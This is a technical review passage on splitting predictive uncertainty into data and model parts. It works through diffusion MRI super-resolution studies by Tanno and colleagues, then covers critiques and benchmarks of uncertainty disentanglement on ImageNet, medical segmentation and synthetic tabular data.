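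Depeweg and colleagues tested whether model uncertainty is a better guide to collecting data than total uncertainty. On three artificial problems, they selected new examples over 150 rounds, using either mutual information (the model part) or total entropy. They measured the average log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better. On a curve whose noise level varied, mutual information scored −1.79 and total entropy −1.92. In a simulated game that sends the player back to the start for going too far, mutual information scored 1.18 and total entropy 0.57. Model uncertainty in the game was highest near the point where players are sent back, because the sudden jumps are harder to learn, although the data were scarcest elsewhere.

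On the remaining problem, where each value came from one of two curves at random, the scores were almost equal at −2.04 and −2.06. The total and the model part both rose where data were scarce, so the two rules chose similar examples. Splitting the uncertainty improves the choice of training cases only when the noisiest cases differ from those with the highest model uncertainty. It takes separate experiments to test whether the two parts respond to their supposed causes in real scans.

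## A full case: sharpening diffusion MRI scans

In a series of studies on diffusion MRI, Tanno and colleagues combined a variance output with variational dropout and carried both kinds of uncertainty through to the measurements that researchers use. They began in 2016 with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. *Bayesian Image Quality Transfer with CNNs* (Tanno, Worrall and colleagues, 2017) replaced the forest with neural networks. Their 2019 preprint doubled the number of people in the training set and added patients with multiple sclerosis. The final version, *Uncertainty modelling in deep learning for safer neuroimage enhancement* (Tanno, Worrall and colleagues, 2021), has the same accuracy results and a larger experiment on the amount of training data.

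### What diffusion MRI measures

Diffusion MRI measures how easily water moves through tissue. The scanner applies magnetic pulses that weaken the signal wherever water molecules drift along a chosen direction, and repeats this for many directions. Water drifts equally in all directions in the brain's fluid-filled spaces, but inside a bundle of nerve fibres it drifts more easily along the fibres than across them. Researchers use this difference to trace the brain's connections, a technique called tractography.

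The simplest description of a voxel is the diffusion tensor, a symmetric 3 × 3 table with six different numbers. It corresponds to an ellipsoid that is longest in the direction where water moves most easily. From the diffusivities λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ along its three axes, researchers calculate the mean diffusivity (MD) and the fractional anisotropy (FA):

MD = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) / 3

FA = √(3/2) · √[Σ (λ_i − MD)²] / √[Σ λ_i²]

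MD measures how easily water moves, averaged over all directions. FA runs from 0, when water moves equally in all directions, to 1, when it moves along a single line. With diffusivity and MD in units of 10⁻³ mm²/s, a fibre bundle with diffusivities of 1.7, 0.3 and 0.3 has an MD of 0.77 and an FA of 0.80. Fluid with a diffusivity of 3.0 in every direction has an MD of 3.0 and an FA of 0.

A richer description called MAP-MRI uses 22 numbers per voxel and can represent two bundles that cross in the same voxel, which a single ellipsoid cannot.

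### Learning from degraded copies

Sharp diffusion scans are scarce because small voxels give little signal. The Human Connectome Project, a large American study of healthy young adults, used a custom-built scanner and a session of about 59 minutes to collect 288 images per person with 1.25 mm voxels. A good hospital scanner, the Siemens Prisma, cannot get enough signal at that size. The patient scans in the study by Tanno and colleagues had 2 mm voxels, about four times the volume.

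In 2014, Daniel Alexander and colleagues proposed a way around this called image quality transfer. A model learns from pairs of good and poor scans to turn a poor scan into a good one. Real pairs are hard to get, so the researchers make the poor scan from the good one. For the neural networks, Tanno and colleagues averaged the raw images over blocks of 2 × 2 × 2 voxels, fitted the tensor to the averaged images, and kept one voxel per block. The result imitates a scan with 2.5 mm voxels. They took 8,000 random pairs of small patches from each of 16 Connectome subjects, 128,000 in all, and set half of them aside for validation.

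The 2016 random forest already gave an uncertainty for each prediction. According to the later papers, this uncertainty corresponded well to the forest's accuracy and was high in abnormal tissue absent from the training data. The forest did not separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty.

### The mean network and the variance network

The mean network predicts the sharp tensor. It has three layers and, going by their sizes, about 143,000 weights. For every coarse voxel, it takes in the surrounding cube of 5 × 5 × 5 voxels, 12.5 mm wide, and returns 48 numbers, six tensor entries for each of eight fine voxels. A final step moves these numbers to their places in the fine grid. Many other sharpening networks enlarge the image before refining it, which takes far more computation in three dimensions. For MAP-MRI, the network has six layers and takes in a cube of 15 × 15 × 15 coarse voxels.

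A variance network of the same design predicts a variance for each of the 48 numbers. The two networks train together on the Gaussian loss but share no layers, unlike in the two-headed design described earlier. Variational dropout adds noise to every layer of both networks, at rates learned during training. Tanno and colleagues tried one noise rate per weight (version I) and one per filter, a group of weights that act together (version II).

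To sharpen a scan, the computer draws 200 sets of weights and runs both networks with each set. The average of the 200 predicted means is the sharpened image, and the law of total variance splits the uncertainty into a data part and a parameter part. One run for a tensor image takes about a second on a graphics processor, so 200 runs in sequence take a little over three minutes. A MAP-MRI run takes ten seconds, so 200 take more than half an hour.

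### How much accuracy improved

Tanno and colleagues tested the networks on 16 other Connectome subjects and on older people from the Lifespan dataset, who were 45 to 75 years old, compared with 22 to 36 in the training set. The Lifespan scans had 1.5 mm voxels and came from a shorter protocol. The table gives the root-mean-square error, where lower is better. Interior voxels have a full 5 × 5 × 5 neighbourhood inside the brain, and all other voxels count as edge voxels.

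| Data | Method | Connectome interior | Connectome edge | Lifespan interior | Lifespan edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Bayesian random forest | 6.972 | 23.110 | 9.926 | 25.208 |
| Tensor | Mean network alone | 6.212 | 13.609 | 8.902 | 16.389 |
| Tensor | With dropout at a fixed rate of 0.1 | 6.319 | 13.738 | 9.093 | 16.489 |
| Tensor | With variational dropout (I) | 6.194 | 13.412 | 8.874 | 16.147 |
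| Tensor | With variance network | 6.135 | 15.469 | 8.885 | 17.208 |
| Tensor | With both (I) | 6.121 | 13.591 | 8.837 | 16.261 |
| Tensor | With both (II) | 6.116 | 13.622 | 8.861 | 16.387 |
| MAP-MRI | Bayesian random forest | 4.838 | 25.523 | 5.949 | 27.509 |
| MAP-MRI | Mean network alone | 2.285 | 9.316 | 4.195 | 11.922 |
| MAP-MRI | With variational dropout (I) | 2.155 | 9.205 | 3.997 | 11.547 |
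| MAP-MRI | With variance network | 1.998 | 11.294 | 3.872 | 12.084 |
| MAP-MRI | With both (I) | 1.951 | 9.102 | 3.572 | 11.037 |
| MAP-MRI | With both (II) | 1.969 | 9.052 | 3.606 | 11.311 |

The relative differences are safer to use than the absolute values. The papers give the tensor errors in units of 10⁻⁴ mm²/s, but an error of 6 × 10⁻⁴ would be almost as large as the MD of white matter, so the power of ten looks wrong. In the text of the later versions, the mean network's advantage over the random forest is also given as 8.5% in the interior and 39.8% at the edge, while the table above gives 10.9% and 41.1%. The percentages in the text match the 2017 results from eight training subjects.

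On tensor images, modelling both kinds of uncertainty lowered the interior error from 6.212 to 6.116, or about 1.5%. The gain is probably real, because the error varied by only about 0.02 across ten networks trained on different random patches. Doubling the number of training subjects helped more. Tanno and colleagues had earlier measured an error of 6.378 for the mean network alone with eight subjects, and with sixteen it fell to 6.212, or about 2.6%. The accuracy gain from modelling uncertainty hardly justifies 200 runs, so the better reason to use these methods on tensor images is the uncertainty map.

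On MAP-MRI the interior error fell from 2.285 to 1.951, about 15%. Outliers may explain part of the difference. Fitting 22 numbers to a noisy voxel sometimes produces absurd values, and the researchers normally clipped the most extreme 0.1% at either end before training. When they left these values in, the interior error of the mean network alone rose by 50%, to 3.425. With the variance network it rose by 13%, to 2.264, and with variational dropout (I) added, by 10%, to 2.138. The Gaussian loss reduces the effect of outliers because it gives a training example less influence when its predicted variance is high.

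The variance network can increase error at the edge of the brain, where voxels mix brain with background. These voxels have large errors and large predicted variances, so they have little influence on the mean network. Adding the variance network alone raised the edge error on tensor images by 14%, from 13.609 to 15.469. Adding variational dropout (I) as well lowered it to 13.591. Tanno and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing effect of dropout, which stops the network from fitting the easy regions too closely. The lowest edge error, 13.412, came from variational dropout without a variance network, so the variance network still increased the error there. Accuracy at the edge matters in practice because tractography often starts or ends in the cortex, at the brain's surface.

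A lower error does not guarantee a more useful scan, so Tanno and colleagues also tried tractography. They had Prisma scans of the same person with 2.5 mm and 1.35 mm voxels. Tractography on the 2.5 mm scan produced a false pathway under the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, but tractography on the 1.35 mm scan did not. Both the networks and the random forest avoided the false pathway better than simple interpolation did. The evidence is a few pictures that the researchers chose to highlight the benefits.

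### Carrying the uncertainty to MD and FA

Most users need error bars on MD, FA or another quantity g calculated from the tensor, rather than on its six entries. The law of total variance applies to any such g, so the total variance of g still splits into a data part and a parameter part.

MD is the easy case because it is also the average of the three diagonal tensor entries, D_xx, D_yy and D_zz. For each set of weights t, the networks' outputs give its mean and variance directly:

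MD_t = (μ_xx + μ_yy + μ_zz) / 3

v_t = (σ²_xx + σ²_yy + σ²_zz) / 9

The average of v_t over the weight sets is the data part, and the variance of MD_t is the parameter part. If each entry has a standard deviation of 0.09, the standard deviation of MD is √(3 × 0.0081 / 9) ≈ 0.052.

This formula treats the errors of the three entries as independent, as the variance network does. If the errors all rose and fell together, the standard deviation of MD would stay at 0.09. Fluid that leaks into a voxel raises all three entries at once, so the true standard deviation probably lies between the formula's value and 0.09, and the formula's error bars are too narrow.

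FA contains squares and a ratio, so no such shortcut exists. The usual solution is nested sampling. The computer draws T sets of weights, draws J random tensors from the Gaussian that each set predicts, and calculates g for every tensor. Tanno and colleagues used 200 sets of weights and 10 tensors per set, or 2,000 tensors in all, to map the two parts separately for MD.

The data part is easy to estimate from these values. Let g_tj be the value from tensor j of set t, and ḡ_t the average for that set. The variance within each set, averaged over the sets, is

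data part = (1/T) Σ_t [1/(J − 1)] Σ_j (g_tj − ḡ_t)²

It is tempting to use the variance of the averages ḡ_t as the parameter part. But each ḡ_t comes from only J random tensors, so it would vary even if all the weight sets were identical. An average of J independent values has a variance of 1/J times that of a single value, and therefore

variance of the ḡ_t = parameter part + (data part) / J

With ten tensors per set, the plain variance of the averages includes one tenth of the data part. The correction is to subtract it:

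parameter part = [1/(T − 1)] Σ_t (ḡ_t − ḡ)² − (data part) / J

where ḡ is the overall average. Suppose the true data part for MD is 0.0016 and the true parameter part is 0.0001. The plain variance then comes out at 0.00026 on average, more than two and a half times the right value. The subtraction removes the excess but leaves the random error. With 200 sets of weights and bell-shaped variation, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 26%. Drawing 100 tensors per set instead of 10 would halve it. This takes little extra computation, because drawing tensors from a Gaussian needs no further runs of the network.

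The formulas in print are different. The 2019 preprint and the journal version both give the parameter part as

(1/T) Σ_t ḡ_t² − [1/((J − 1)T) · Σ g_tj]²

The bracket should contain the overall average, but it divides the sum of T × J values by T × (J − 1), which makes the average too large by a factor of 10/9. With an average MD of 0.80 and the variances above, the formula gives 0.640 − 0.790 = −0.15, but a variance can't be negative. The printed formula for the data part has a similar error and gives 0.073 instead of 0.0016. The published maps look sensible, so the code that produced them presumably used a different calculation. If it used the plain variance of the averages, each parameter map contains a faint copy of the data map. The Gaussian density in both versions also lacks the factor of −½ in its exponent.

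FA is zero only if all three diffusivities are equal, so noise raises it in regions such as fluid, where they are equal. True diffusivities of 3.0, 3.0 and 3.0 give an FA of 0, while a random draw of 3.3, 3.0 and 2.7 gives 0.10. In such regions, the average FA of the sampled tensors is therefore higher than the FA of the average tensor, and a user has to decide which to report.

MD and FA are measured in each voxel, but researchers often report an average over a whole structure. To get the parameter part of that average's uncertainty, one can calculate the average separately for each set of weights and then take the variance. This works because all voxels share the same weights. The data part is harder to calculate because it depends on how the errors in different voxels are correlated. If MD has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 1,000 voxels and the errors are independent, the regional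 average has a standard deviation of 0.0016. With a correlation of only 0.2 between voxels, it is 0.022, about fourteen times as large.

### Flagging unreliable voxels

To test whether the uncertainty map shows where the sharpened image is wrong, Tanno and colleagues called a voxel risky if its MD error was above 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ mm²/s, about a fifth of the MD of white matter. (The papers print the unit inverted, as s/mm².) The risky voxels lay mostly in the fluid and at the brain's outer boundary. They then chose a cut-off for the predicted uncertainty on the training subjects and applied it unchanged to new people.

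The cut-off caught 96% of the risky voxels in the Lifespan scans and more than 90% in the Connectome test scans. The Lifespan result is encouraging because both the people and the scanning protocol differed from those in training. The number of Lifespan subjects tested is unclear, since it is ten in the text but 16 in the caption for this test.

A warning map can catch nearly all risky voxels if it flags enough of the scan, and Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that theirs also flags many safe ones. Suppose 175 of 1,000 voxels are risky and the map catches 168 of them. If it also flags one in five of the 825 safe voxels, it adds 165 false warnings, and about half of all warnings are wrong. The researchers suggest showing the sharpened image only where uncertainty is low and keeping the original scan elsewhere. With this many false warnings, a clinician would also lose the sharpening in many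 safe voxels.

Another doubt is that a simple rule flagging all fluid and the whole outer boundary would also catch most of the risky voxels. The test did not compare the uncertainty map with such a rule. Tanno and colleagues report that the uncertainty was closely related to the brightness of the MD map. They also point to exceptions, such as a region of grey matter with a higher MD but lower uncertainty, and uncertainty that varies within the central fluid, where the MD is nearly constant. These exceptions suggest that the uncertainty map contains more than brightness, but they don't show how much more.

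The researchers describe the results for FA as similar, but report a "detection rate" of 10% on Connectome scans and 8% on Lifespan scans. These figures are probably the shares of risky voxels that the map missed.

### A cyst, a glioma and multiple sclerosis

The training subjects were healthy, so abnormal tissue should raise the parameter part. One Connectome test subject had a small benign cyst, a pocket of fluid near the back of the brain. The researchers had a sharp scan of this subject, so they could compare the uncertainty with the actual error. The error and the data part were both low inside the cyst, because uniform fluid is easy to sharpen. The parameter part was high there despite the low error, because healthy brains contain few such regions.

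The parameter part was also much smaller than the data part overall, and the researchers had to draw it on a scale five times finer to make it visible. This makes the sampling correction important. If the true parameter variance was a fifth of the data variance, failing to subtract a tenth of the data variance would make the parameter estimate 50% too high. This error could not explain the high parameter values inside the cyst, because the data part was low there.

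The patients' scans are closer to clinical use but harder to interpret, because there were no sharp scans of these patients to serve as ground truth. In a patient with a glioma, the parameter part was high in the tumour core and in some speckled artefacts, while the data part was high across the whole tumour and the swelling around it. In a patient with multiple sclerosis, the parameter part was high across much of the lesions that a neurologist had outlined, while the data part was high mainly where tissue borders on fluid. Without ground truth, the maps cannot show whether the sharpened image was wrong in the highlighted places. The sharpened images had no obvious artefacts, but they could have lost detail without showing any.

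The patients' scans also differed from the training scans in voxel size, noise and the strength of the magnetic pulses. These differences affect the whole scan, so they don't explain why the lesions stand out within it. Brightness might explain it, because dropout noise tends to grow with the size of the input. But in the multiple sclerosis maps, the lesions had at least as much parameter uncertainty as the central fluid, which has a far higher MD, and this counts against brightness as the explanation. In the glioma, data uncertainty was high in the same place as parameter uncertainty, so an uncorrected estimate would have exaggerated the highlight.

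### More training data

If the parameter part measures a lack of data, it should fall as the training set grows. Tanno and colleagues first showed this in the preprint, for the subject with the cyst. For the journal version, they trained ten networks at each training-set size and averaged the results over all the Connectome test subjects. With variational dropout, the parameter part fell as the number of patches increased, and the data part stayed roughly constant. With fixed-rate dropout, either on-off or Gaussian, the parameter part hardly changed, as the variance formula given earlier for a single linear unit predicts.

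Both versions print the loss for variational dropout with the KL penalty inside the sum over training pairs, so it counts once for every pair. More data would then not outweigh the penalty, and we would expect the learned noise to shrink little. Since it did shrink, the code probably counted the penalty only once in total, as the theory requires.

All the training sets came from the same 16 people, so the larger sets only contained more patches from the same brains. Patches from one brain resemble each other, but the loss counts each as independent evidence. The parameter part of the uncertainty may therefore become too small for a person whose anatomy differs from that of all 16, no matter how many patches the network has learned from. Adding people instead of patches would test this.

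### What the model leaves out

The Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent a voxel that could be either healthy tissue or a lesion. Averaging over 200 sets of weights could in principle produce several peaks, but Tanno and colleagues found that the sampled images were not very diverse. They also approximate the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, which covers only one region of good solutions.

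The model treats voxels and patches as independent given the coarse scan. This can make regional error bars too wide or too narrow. Suppose a coarse voxel with a value of 35 covers two fine voxels, whose values are equally likely to be 10 and 60 or 60 and 10. Each fine voxel has a standard deviation of 25. If their errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 18, but the coarse scan fixes the average at 35, so its true uncertainty is zero. Across larger distances, errors are more likely to be in the same direction, as when the network misplaces a whole border, so assuming independence makes regional error bars too narrow.

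The networks for tensor images also use only a cube 12.5 mm wide. They cannot use the shape of a whole tumour or its position in the brain, so unfamiliar tissue with a familiar local texture may not raise the parameter part of the uncertainty.

Finally, the coarse training scans are simulated by averaging over blocks, which only roughly reproduces the noise and distortions of a real coarse scan. Replacing the block average with another interpolation method made little difference, and the Prisma example worked on a real coarse scan, but the researchers ask for more thorough tests before clinical use. They also note that a voxel's error is a poor measure of clinical harm. Losing one lesion can change a diagnosis, while a small error spread over healthy tissue may not matter.

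### Newer methods

Later diffusion MRI research has focused more on the uncertainty of tissue measurements than on sharpening. Karimi, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-free posterior estimation and uncertainty quantification for diffusion MRI models*, point out that researchers rarely estimate how uncertainty affects derived measures such as FA. Their method first finds the number of crossing fibre bundles in a voxel, then estimates a posterior for the tissue parameters. Consagra, Ning and Rathi (2025), in *A deep learning approach to multi-fiber parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification*, break a similar problem into a series of smaller ones and solve each with its own network. Unlike a single tensor, both methods can represent several bundles in one voxel. They work at the scan's existing resolution, so their uncertainty estimates do not cover the spatial detail that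 a higher-resolution scan would show.

Noise is a particular concern when a network trained on research scans is used on hospital scans. According to the review *Diffusion MRI with machine learning*, learned methods can give deceptively confident answers on noisy data, whereas the answers from classical fitting vary more as noise increases. This concern applies to the glioma and multiple sclerosis scans, which were noisier than the scans from which the variance network learned its noise levels.

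*Beyond Nyquist*, a comparison of networks that sharpen MRI scans, describes a method that takes less computation because it needs no retraining. The network processes flipped and rotated copies of the input, and the differences between the results serve as an uncertainty map. This works even if a manufacturer gives no access to the network's weights. The map measures how stable the output is, so it misses errors that the network makes in every orientation. A diffusion tensor also has to be flipped or rotated along with the image, because its entries refer to fixed directions.

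Generative models remove more of the Gaussian's limits. The review *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* describes methods that learn a posterior over whole images and draw many possible reconstructions of the same scan, whose variance gives an uncertainty map. Each draw is a complete image, so a lesion can appear in some draws and not others, and neighbouring voxels vary together. To get error bars for a region's average FA, one calculates the average in every draw and takes the spread, without assuming that voxels are independent.

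However, the draws are only as accurate as the learned posterior. A model trained mostly on healthy brains may give a lesion a probability of 2% when the true figure is 30%. There is then a 74% chance that none of 15 draws shows the lesion, which would leave the uncertainty map blank at that spot. A model can also draw a convincing lesion where the patient has none.

Each draw can be degraded again and compared with the recorded scan. This catches some of these errors, but it misses errors in detail that the degradation removes, such as a bright speck in the wrong layer of a thick slice. Counting lesions, as Khodakarami and colleagues did for FLAIR scans in 2026, is a more direct test. For a generative model, this would mean comparing how often a lesion appears across the draws with how often the sharp scan contains one.

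## Does the division identify the real causes?

In the diffusion MRI study, the parameter part of the uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and the data part hardly changed. We would expect this if the first measured a lack of data and the second measured noise in the data. But every training scan showed a healthy brain, and training on more scans of healthy brains may not reduce the uncertainty about a tumour. A high parameter part may therefore not mean that more training data would help.

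### When more of the same data does not help

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves with a small example that a common definition of model uncertainty can contradict the standard measure of it. The definition is the part of the uncertainty that disappears with enough training data. The measure is the mutual information between the answer and whatever is unknown about the true relation.

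In a medical version of the example, all the training scans come from scanner A, and a hospital wants to use the network on scanner B. On scanner A, a bright rim is equally common in malignant and benign tumours. On scanner B, either all tumours with a rim are malignant or all are benign, but nobody yet knows which. Before anyone has labelled a scan from B, the best prediction for a tumour with a rim is a 50% chance of malignancy, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit.

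Someone who knew the rule for scanner B would have no uncertainty, so the data part is zero and the measure assigns the whole bit to model uncertainty. A million more scans from A would leave it at 1 bit, because they contain no information about the rule for B. One labelled scan from B would remove it completely. The bit therefore doesn't fit the definition of model uncertainty, because more training data from A doesn't reduce it. It can't be data uncertainty either, because that part is zero.

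Young resolves the contradiction by using three categories instead of two:

- **Data uncertainty** remains even if the true relation is known.
- **Sample-reducible model uncertainty** disappears with more data from the same source.
- **Mechanism-reducible model uncertainty** disappears only with data from a different source.

For the network trained on healthy brains, much of the uncertainty about tumours is probably mechanism-reducible, because only scans of tumours would reduce it.

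The result also holds when the rule is imperfect. If the rim on scanner B indicates the right answer only 90% of the time, the model uncertainty is 0.53 bits, and scans from A still don't reduce it. Ten labelled scans from B reduce it to below 0.01 bits on average. The result also holds when scans from B are rare but not excluded from training. If one scan in 10,000 comes from B, a training set of 5,000 scans has a 61% chance of containing none, so on average at least 61% of the model uncertainty remains.

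More data from the familiar source can even increase the uncertainty. In a version of the example with smooth curves, Young found that the model part rose by about a quarter when the number of training points increased from 2 to 32. The extra points made each possible rule's prediction more precise, which made the conflict between the rules clearer.

One could object that "reducible" only means reducible in principle, by some kind of data. Young accepts this reading but points out that one then has to state which data can be collected, and this leads back to the three categories. Much software still relies on the narrower reading. Some systems respond to high model uncertainty by collecting more of the usual data, and researchers often validate an estimate by showing that it falls as the dataset grows.

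The proof does not contradict the definition of model uncertainty as the spread that comes from not knowing the true relation, because that definition does not imply that more data will reduce the spread. But the usual advice to collect more training scans whenever model uncertainty is high should specify where those scans should come from.

### When ensembles agree too much or disagree arbitrarily

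Young also proves two results about ensembles. One concerns networks that train on many related problems and then make predictions for a new one. Suppose the rim on scanner B means "malignant" in half of the training problems and "benign" in the other half, and nothing in the input shows which kind of problem it is. Predicting 50% minimizes the loss, so every network learns to do that. The networks then agree with each other, even though the rule for the new problem is still unknown.

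In a simulation of the 90% version, the true mutual information was 0.53 bits throughout, but the estimate from eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits after ten training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000.

Hospitals normally train an ensemble on one dataset rather than on many problems. For this case, Young analyses a linear model with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and training stops at the one closest to the random starting weights. Doubling the standard deviation of the starting weights quadruples the variance between the trained models, even though the data stay the same. A simulation with 60 weights and 20 examples matched this relationship to within about 2%. The ensemble variance was correct only when the starting weights had the same spread as the prior.

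In the linear model used for the second result, the ensemble variance is wrong by the same factor for every input, so it still ranks the inputs correctly. A user could still find the least certain scans, but error bars would need rescaling. Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the two cases, but neither proof shows how large the errors are in an imaging network.

### Conflicting definitions

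Researchers also disagree about what the two parts should measure. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects seven definitions from the literature. Suppose a learner has narrowed the probability of a mutation to two possibilities, 0% and 100%. If model uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is as high as it can be. If it means the number of models that remain plausible, it is almost as low as it can be, since there are only two. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar cases the learner has seen.

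Researchers similarly disagree about model bias, such as the error of a straight line fitted to a curve. Some count it as data uncertainty because more data can't remove it, while others count it as model uncertainty because a more flexible model could.

Kirchhof and colleagues also cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who regard the labels as the modeller's choice. On this view, uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller intends to reduce it and aleatoric otherwise. The label for uncertainty caused by a thick FLAIR slice would depend on whether the hospital is willing to scan the patient again. This is close to Young's conclusion that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data one may collect.

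Kirchhof and colleagues want to keep the terms, which they consider useful for conveying a rough intention and for choosing training cases, but they ask researchers to state exactly what they mean each time. A related blog post, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, recommends starting from the task or from a list of the sources of uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) likewise argues that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers care about, and that the popular entropy-based measures can be poor estimators.

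The division can still work well in simple problems. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) tests it on points from two overlapping clusters. With samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the careful but slow method mentioned earlier, the data part was high where the clusters overlapped and the model part was high where there were few training points. Large networks need cheaper approximations, which may not separate the two parts as cleanly.

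### The ImageNet benchmark

Estimates of data uncertainty and model uncertainty are entangled if they do not vary separately with their supposed causes. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the first large test for entanglement in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They compared 18 methods on the ImageNet photographs and applied the entropy split to the 12 that produce a range of predictions. They calculated the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both rank the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

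The correlation between the data part and the model part was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods. An image with a high data part nearly always had a high model part too, so the model part added little information.

Some correlation between the estimates is legitimate, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, and a network therefore has fewer examples to learn from where the labels are least clear. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They found a pair of estimates from separate methods with a correlation of only 0.15. One method measured how far an image's features were from those of the training images, and the other used the ordinary uncertainty of a softmax network. The distance method detected distorted images best, but they had tuned it on distortions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when the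 distortions were one level stronger.

The benchmark could show that the two parts were too similar, but not which of them was wrong, because it had no true value of model uncertainty to compare with.

### Nineteen combinations on medical images

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues asked the same question about medical segmentation, using the lung CT scans, throat MRI scans and eye photographs described earlier. They combined four ways of modelling data uncertainty (softmax, stochastic segmentation networks, the Probabilistic U-Net and diffusion) with four ways of modelling model uncertainty (ensembles, dropout and two versions of SWAG) or with none. This gave 19 pairs instead of 20, because softmax can't be paired with none: a single softmax network always gives the same answer.

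They tested each combination on three tasks. In theory, the model part should be best at detecting unfamiliar images, the data part at showing where experts disagree, and the total at giving calibrated probabilities. To measure entanglement, the researchers compared the score U_c of the part that theory recommends with the score U_i of a part that it doesn't:

Δ = (arctan(U_c / U_i) − 45°) / 45°

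For calibration, where a lower score is better, the sign is reversed. If the model part ranks an unfamiliar image above a familiar one 80% of the time and the data part does so 60% of the time, Δ is 0.18. Δ is zero if both do equally well. Its maximum is 1 in principle, but guessing already scores 50% in this task, so a perfect model part and a useless data part would give only 0.41.

The recommended part did better in most cases. The table gives average ranks over the three tasks, from 1 (best) to 19, for performance and then for Δ:

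| Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Lung CT | Throat MRI | Eye photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Ensemble | 4.8 / 6.4 | 1.6 / 4.8 | 2.5 / 5.0 |
| Stochastic segmentation network | Ensemble | 7.9 / 10.3 | 2.8 / 5.1 | 5.5 / 5.6 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | Ensemble | 8.4 / 9.1 | 12.6 / 6.7 | 6.9 / 6.2 |
| Diffusion | Ensemble | 3.7 / 6.5 | 7.8 / 7.7 | 9.8 / 7.5 |
| Softmax | Dropout | 10.5 / 9.9 | 4.3 / 8.4 | 5.4 / 10.2 |

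A plain ensemble of five softmax networks had the best performance rank on two datasets and the second best on the third, behind a diffusion ensemble. It also had the best rank for Δ on all three. This is surprising because the model part of the softmax methods was especially small compared with the data part. Evidently, a small model part can still rank the images usefully.

Model uncertainty and data uncertainty also seemed to be entangled. How well a method detects unfamiliar images should depend only on how it represents model uncertainty. The results of ensembles did differ from those of the other methods, but the other methods' results also depended on how they represented data uncertainty, especially on the lung scans.

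Christensen and colleagues warn against reading too much into single values of Δ, because the task can affect them. For example, they made some lung scans unfamiliar by blurring them, which also removes detail and so raises the true data uncertainty. A data part that responds to the blur may therefore be working correctly. Comparing methods on the same task is safer, but the comparison still uses detection as a stand-in for model uncertainty.

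The good result for softmax also has a limited scope. The test of expert disagreement compared uncertainty maps pixel by pixel, so a method could do well without producing realistic outlines. Anyone who needs complete alternative outlines, or error bars on a tumour's area, still needs a generative model. All the images were also small crops around the structure of interest, which makes segmentation easier than on a full scan.

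### A benchmark with known uncertainty

Real scans don't come with a true value for model uncertainty. For *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) therefore built datasets in which they could calculate it. They kept the inputs from 13 real tables of data, such as chemical measurements of wines, and replaced the answers with the output of a random function drawn from a known distribution, plus a known amount of noise. Because they knew how the answers arose, they could work out which functions remained plausible given the training data.

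They define model uncertainty as the expected squared distance between a method's prediction and the plausible true functions. It has two components:

model uncertainty = variance of the plausible functions + (their mean − the prediction)²

The second component is the predictor's own bias. Disagreement between networks can't reveal a bias they share, as in the earlier example of networks that predict 44 when the true average is 50.

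The researchers tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, varying the noise, the type of function and the coverage of the training data. The rank correlation between the estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for data uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for model uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best, one of them a version of SNGP. An evidential network was among the worst. Every method's estimate of model uncertainty was closer to the variance of the plausible functions than to the full model uncertainty, which also includes bias, so the methods mostly missed the bias.

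Wizgall and colleagues also checked how strongly the two parts should be correlated. The true data uncertainty and the variance of the plausible functions had a correlation of 0.42. This makes sense because noise makes the true relation harder to learn. If we estimate a value from ten measurements, the variance of the estimate is a tenth of the noise variance, so tripling the noise variance triples both. The table shows how far some of the methods departed from the true correlation:

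| Method | Correlation between the estimated parts | Excess over the truth, without bias | Excess over the truth, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP with predicted noise | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.34 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |

Ensembles are hardly entangled if the target is only the variance of the plausible functions. The entanglement is much weaker than on ImageNet, but the two benchmarks differ in so many ways that the reason is unclear. When the target also includes bias, every method in the table is too strongly coupled.

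A further experiment casts doubt on a popular test of model uncertainty. The researchers trained the methods on white wines and used the model part of the uncertainty to detect red ones. The best methods in the main benchmark also did well here, but red wines have such different measurements that distance from the training data alone picks out the red wine in a red-white pair 98% of the time. When the researchers kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the ranking of the methods was almost unrelated to their ranking in the main benchmark. The ensemble came first with 67%, while the two methods that had estimated model uncertainty best scored 53% and 55%, close to guessing.

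Detecting unfamiliar cases is therefore a different task from estimating model uncertainty. A hospital that mainly wants to catch scans from another machine should test how well its method catches them. A good result on that test, or on the detection task with the medical images, wouldn't show that the estimate of model uncertainty is accurate.

The benchmark has limits. It covers only regression on tabular data, and its networks are much smaller than those that segment brain scans. Methods also did somewhat better when the true function came from a distribution like their prior. Finally, a rank correlation does not depend on scale, so a method could score perfectly even if its error bars were ten times too narrow.

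### Why the two parts become entangled

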